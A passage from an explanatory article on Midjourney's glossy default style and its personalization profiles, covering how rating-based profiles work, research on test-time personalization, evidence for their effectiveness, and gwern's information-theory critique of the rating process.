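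Or perhaps Midjourney's users like glossy pictures. Gwern complained that the ranking page was full of interiors, food and "glossy marketing crap", all made from users' prompts, and he blamed the raters as well as the models. If most people ask for such pictures and vote for them, a glossy default serves the majority correctly, and the critics are in the 40%.

The company also makes deliberate choices. 80 Level's *Midjourney Founder on the Tool's Goal, Whether AI Will Replace Artists*, which draws on a 2022 interview with Holz, reported that Midjourney was not designed to create photorealistic images. When the company released an early test of version 8, it recommended "raw" mode to anyone who wanted photos or a plainer look, so it evidently doesn't intend the default to be plain.

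The largest study of repetition in Midjourney can't show which of these explanations is right. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) looked for "default images", similar pictures that appear in response to unrelated prompts. They first tried 130 prompts the model was unlikely to understand, including invented names, misspellings, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Ten pictures appeared repeatedly, including one of a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

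They then gathered 757,728 images that users had made from 189,432 short prompts between July 2022 and March 2025. A program grouped the images that looked alike and discarded groups whose prompts had similar words or meanings. That left 4,715 groups with 36,243 images in total, or 4.84% of the collection. The researchers left out prompts longer than 25 characters, which give the model more information, so this figure isn't an estimate for Midjourney as a whole.

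The study is good evidence that unrelated requests can get similar pictures. But the researchers had no version of Midjourney trained without ratings for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether ratings were responsible. They suspect gaps in the training data, which would make the model produce something generic when a prompt contains an unfamiliar word. They acknowledge that nobody can determine the cause from outside a closed platform.

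Two findings by Simonen and colleagues suggest that ratings explain at most part of the repetition. First, the ten recurring pictures appeared even with stylize set to 0, where the default style should be weakest. However, the researchers had also fixed the starting noise, which makes repetition more likely. Second, version 3 already had default images, some with the same motifs as those of version 4, the earliest version known to have had a rating party, though Midjourney may have used ratings before then. The study left out version 7 and all personalized images, so it couldn't check whether a user's own ratings would stop the repetition.

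## How personalization works and how well

Users can move away from Midjourney's pooled default by adding --p to a prompt. When Midjourney launched the feature in June 2024, it said that --p makes the model more likely to fill gaps in a prompt with the user's own preferences than with the community's. According to The Decoder, Holz had told users before the launch that personalization changes the model's bias and isn't a style, and that explicit instructions in the prompt take priority. So if two people ask for a knight with green hair, both should get green hair, but the armour, the light and the knight's expression can follow each person's taste.

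### From clicks to a code

At launch, a user had to make roughly 200 choices, either by ranking pairs of images or by liking images on the site's explore page. After that, typing --p made Midjourney add a short code to the prompt. According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, an older help page, anyone can put another user's code after --p to apply that user's preferences to their own images.

A code refers to one state of a profile. niji・journey's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024), a post about the anime model that Midjourney develops with the company Spellbrush, says that the code changes as the user rates more images, and that users can return to different versions of their style by using different codes. One example in the post, "q9qrcqo", has seven letters and digits, which can hold at most about 36 bits, so the code is presumably a label for a record on Midjourney's servers and doesn't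 contain the user's taste.

The stylize setting controls how strongly the profile applies. At 0 the profile has no effect. The default is 100 and the maximum is 1000. When Midjourney released its early test of version 8 in March 2026, it encouraged people to use personalization and "even crank it" to 1000.

Midjourney has changed personalization a good deal since 2024. In December 2024, it let users keep several profiles (for context, see The Decoder's *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support*). According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile now needed 40 ratings to get started and should be fairly stable by 200. Another 1,800 ratings would still improve it, but nobody should "practically need 10,000 anymore".

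By May 2025, niji・journey users had a Global profile and could create extra ones for particular projects. niji・journey's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025) explained that liking an image now affected the Global profile only very slightly and the extra profiles not at all. Users could also blend two profiles by listing both codes.

Version 7, released in April 2025, was the first model with personalization on by default. People had to rate around 200 images before they could use it, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model*. Version 8.1 also requires an unlocked Global profile, according to Midjourney's *Version*. The requirement gives Midjourney ratings from every user of these models, including people who would never join a rating party. Midjourney hasn't said whether it uses these ratings to set the default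 style.

In 2026, some time after niji 7 came out in January, Midjourney introduced a new way to build a profile, in which users scroll through images and click the ones they like. Midjourney said in *Personalization and Web Updates* that this would be faster, more accurate and more fun, and would spare people the anxiety of one-on-one comparisons. In July, it said that version 8.2 would match personal taste better, most noticeably for people with "a ton of ratings", and that it had enlarged and improved the pool of images for new profiles. Version 7 profiles still work with version 8.2, according to Midjourney's *Using the Website*. gen-ai.news' *Alpha Changelog* (2026) reported that in September the company added previews of a user's selected styles to the sidebar of its test site.

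### Profiles, moodboards and references

Midjourney has several other ways to steer an image without words, and they are easy to confuse with a profile:

| Feature | What the user provides | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Choices among images that Midjourney shows | A general taste |
| Moodboard | A set of images the user has picked | A style for a project |
| Style reference | An image or a style code | One specific look |
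| Edit model references | Up to four images | Particular people or things, and edits |

A moodboard suits someone who already has pictures in the style they want. They can upload the pictures, link to them or take them from their own Midjourney gallery, whereas a profile can only reflect their choices among the images Midjourney shows them. Midjourney's *Moodboards* describes moodboards as covering a wider aesthetic range than style references. Moodboards are technically a form of personalization, so they also use --p and the stylize setting, and users can combine them with profiles.

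Researchers often use "personalization" in a different sense, to mean training a model on a few photographs so that it can draw a particular dog or person. Midjourney handles such requests with reference images. According to Midjourney's *Edit Model*, the edit model replaces two older reference features and works alongside personalization. A user could supply a picture of their dog and still use their profile to determine the lighting.

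### What a profile might be

Midjourney hasn't disclosed how a profile changes the picture. In the week of the launch, a researcher who designs interfaces for AI guessed that Midjourney trains either a steering vector or a small adapter. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the network's internal activity to shift its output. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the unchanged main model. Either would fit what users see, since a program can scale it up or down, as stylize does, and can blend two vectors or two adapters.

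Neither would normally work with a new model, though, because both depend on the old model's internals. Yet version 8, which Midjourney called "an entirely new model", accepted version 7 profiles. The company may have kept everyone's ratings and recalculated the profiles, or it may store users' tastes in a form that doesn't depend on the image model.

Bai, Hu and colleagues have published a method of the second kind. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, describe each person's taste with 50 numbers. To get there, they had a vision-language model label 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style, palette and mood. They compressed those labels into 50 dimensions, then trained a network to score any image on all of them. These dimensions are the same for everyone. What differs is the weight $\lambda_u$ that a user $u$ gives to each, and the user's score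 for image $x$ under prompt $c$ is the weighted sum:

$$r_u(c,x) = \lambda_u \cdot s(c,x)$$

The weights are fitted to the user's past choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. As a two-dimensional example, suppose image A is 2 points more saturated than image B and 1 point less sparse. A user with a weight of −0.8 on saturation and 0.5 on sparseness would score A 2.1 points lower than B and pick it 11% of the time. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would pick A 62% of the time.

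Weights estimated from only a few choices could be very wrong. The method therefore starts each user at the crowd's average weights and penalizes departures from them, so a new user's weights stay close to the average at first and move away from it as the user makes more choices.

The researchers tested this method on 631 of the heaviest raters in Pick-a-Pic, and it predicted about 77% of choices it hadn't seen. Using one shared set of weights instead lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on how much each person had rated. Personal weights clearly helped even for people with only 11 to 20 training pairs. Going beyond 50 dimensions made almost no difference. The 77% may be somewhat too high, because in Pick-a-Pic the winning image stayed on screen for the next comparison. Unless the researchers kept such comparisons together, the same image could appear in both the training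 and test data.

The method adjusts the starting noise 30 times to raise the user's score, without changing the image model. The personalized images won 63.0% of comparisons against the plain model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, while adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt won only 55.7%. General measures of quality hardly changed, so the method wasn't simply making prettier pictures. But the comparisons were judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rather than by the users, based on a taste profile it had written after seeing ten of the user's past choices.

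Midjourney probably doesn't generate images this way, because one picture takes more than 30 times the usual computing. Each adjustment requires running the whole image model and then calculating back through it. Still, the method shows that a useful profile can be very small, and that a company could build one from the kind of clicks Midjourney collects.

The researcher who suggested steering vectors also complained that personalization explores the model for users, so they get the result but learn less about the tool than they would by experimenting with prompts and settings. That seems right. A profile is also hard to correct. A user who dislikes what a moodboard does can remove a picture and look again, but with a profile they can only rate more images and hope the results improve.

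A profile can predict a user's choices well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Bai and colleagues invented five users with known weights on five measures of image quality. Given 100 choices from each user, the method predicted about 90% of their other choices, but it gave one user a weight of 0.44 on a measure whose true weight was 0.22.

### Does it work?

Before the launch, Holz said that 95% of participants in internal tests had rated the personalized version as significantly better than the standard model. Midjourney didn't publish the design of these tests, so it's unclear how many people took part or whether they knew which images were personalized. Anyone who had just rated hundreds of pictures would also have had a reason to favor the result. The 95% is a share of people, so it doesn't show how often each person preferred the personalized images. If each person had compared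 50 pairs, with a 62% chance of preferring the personalized image each time, about 95% of them would have preferred it in most of their comparisons.

niji・journey described an informal test with a better design. Participants ranked pairs, the team generated images in many categories from the resulting profiles, and someone shuffled all the images into one stack. The participants then picked their favorites. The author thought many of the images looked dubious, but reported that their owners "never fail to pick them every time".

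That is hard to take literally. In the test by Maerten and colleagues, people's ratings imply that an image tuned to their own taste would beat one tuned to somebody else's only about 54% of the time. Midjourney's profiles may well work better because they draw on far more ratings, but niji・journey doesn't report how many participants or pictures there were.

The same post reports that early in development, the team invited ten people to produce about 10,000 ratings each, and three of the resulting styles were identical. Two people hadn't shown up, so the organizer had done the ratings three times. This suggests that a person's ratings produce a stable profile, even if many individual clicks are close to random. But it was a single accident, and a profile could be repeatable without matching what its owner wants to look at.

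A profile can also reveal things about the person who made it. The team noticed that women had made all the profiles that produced especially handsome men. It could also tell how much somebody liked cats from the images their profile produced for the prompt "a cat in pajamas". Bai and colleagues warn that learned preferences may reveal sensitive information, which is a risk for users who post their codes in public.

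Users mostly like the results of personalization but are less positive about the rating it requires. After 5,445 ratings, gwern could "definitely see the difference" and found that personalization helped counter the Midjourney look, but thought the ratings after about the first 400 had added very little. In reply, flipvertical said that most of the roughly 2,000 images they had ranked were "crap", yet their profile had somehow captured some of their key tastes, including a feeling for narrative detail. Neither user compared images blind.

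### What a click is worth

Gwern's argument about cost rests on information theory. If the system expects a user to pick the left image with probability $p$, the average information in the click, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If a user is equally likely to pick either image in a pair, their choice provides exactly 1 bit of information. If the odds are 95:5, the expected choice provides only 0.07 bits and the unexpected one 4.32 bits, for a weighted average of 0.286 bits. Gwern suspected that 50 well-chosen pairs could be more informative than 1,500 of the existing ones.

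However, an unpredictable click doesn't always teach the system anything. Suppose the system can't tell whether a user loves or hates watercolours. A user who loves them would pick the watercolour from a pair 95% of the time, and one who hates them 5% of the time, so the system's prediction is 50:50. Of the 1 bit in the click, 0.29 comes from the user's own inconsistency and 0.71 is about their taste. If the same user picks at random between two almost identical watercolours, that click is also 50:50 and carries 1 bit, but it's all noise. The most useful pairs are therefore those where the system can't predict the choice but the user has a clear preference.

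Gwern's advice to make the images "as similar as possible" works only up to a point. Midjourney's calibration rounds instead used pairs whose aesthetics differ strongly. Two pictures of the same harbour, one in ink and one in neon, would fit both approaches. Gwern's criticism applies when the subject changes too, because the system then can't tell whether the user was choosing a style or a subject.

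Pairs of images that differ in every way can still be useful. Suppose a profile has 50 weights and the user rates 200 pairs. If each pair differed in only one respect, there would be four clicks for each weight. If every pair differs in all 50, each click gives a little information about every weight, and a statistical fit can separate their effects. But this fails when the system doesn't measure the deciding feature. If someone rejects swimsuit photographs because of the swimsuits, and the system tracks only colour and texture, it will attribute the rejections to colour and texture. Pick-a-Pic avoids much of this problem by showing two images for the same prompt.

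niji・journey's advice to raters points to another trade-off. It told them to skip any pair in which they liked neither picture, and said that 200 ratings of pictures they really liked were worth more than 1,000 of pictures they didn't. But it also warned that a person who rates only pictures of women will get a profile that can't draw a good man.

Several of Midjourney's later changes bear on the criticism. It lowered the threshold in December 2024, which suggests that it had learned to get more out of each rating. The larger and better pool for version 8.2 addresses gwern's complaints about repeated and malformed images. If that version does benefit people with many ratings, the old plateau at 400 may have come partly from how the system used their ratings. Scrolling could also help, because choosing one image from ten provides up to 3.3 bits of information, though Midjourney can't be sure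 that the user looked at the other nine. The company hasn't said whether it now picks images based on what it still doesn't know about a user, which was gwern's main request.

Gwern's *Midjourney Personalization Flaws* calls personalization inefficient, noisy and crude, "but still useful and recommended". Gwern had advised people to stop rating once personalization took effect, but went on to make more than 9,000 ratings.

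### Thirteen bits out of 65

Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025) uses those ratings in estimating how much personalization contributes to a finished picture. It argues that a careless AI image is unsatisfying because its maker put so little information into it. For one illustration, of an eye in a jar, gwern added up the upper limits: 13 bits from personalization, 9 from a style reference, 20 from the text prompt, 20 from repeatedly picking the best of four images, and about 3 from editing and enlarging. The total is about 65 bits, compared with fewer than 10 for a typical blog illustration. Gwern concluded that personalization can easily contribute as much as half a prompt.

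The figure of 13 bits comes from $\log_2(9{,}000)$, the information needed to pick one item from a list of 9,000. That formula works for choosing from a grid, where picking one image of four takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, but it is wrong for gwern's 9,000 ratings. Each rating was a separate choice that could carry up to 1 bit, so together they could carry as many as 9,000 bits, or about 2,600 if every answer was 95% predictable.

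The profile's contribution to the picture depends on how far it narrows the search, not on that larger number, because most of what the ratings contain has no bearing on an eye in a jar. If gwern would keep one image in 40 without personalization and one in 10 with it, the profile makes a good image four times as likely and saves 2 bits. If it makes a good image 8,000 times as likely, it saves 13 bits. Anyone with a profile could estimate this by generating a few hundred images with it and a few hundred without, judging them blind, and counting how many they would keep from each set.

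Gwern's practical point holds whatever the exact number of bits. Writing a prompt and selecting from the results takes work for every new picture, whereas a profile, once made, improves all of them with no further effort. For someone who makes hundreds of images, even 2 bits per image would justify an evening spent rating images.
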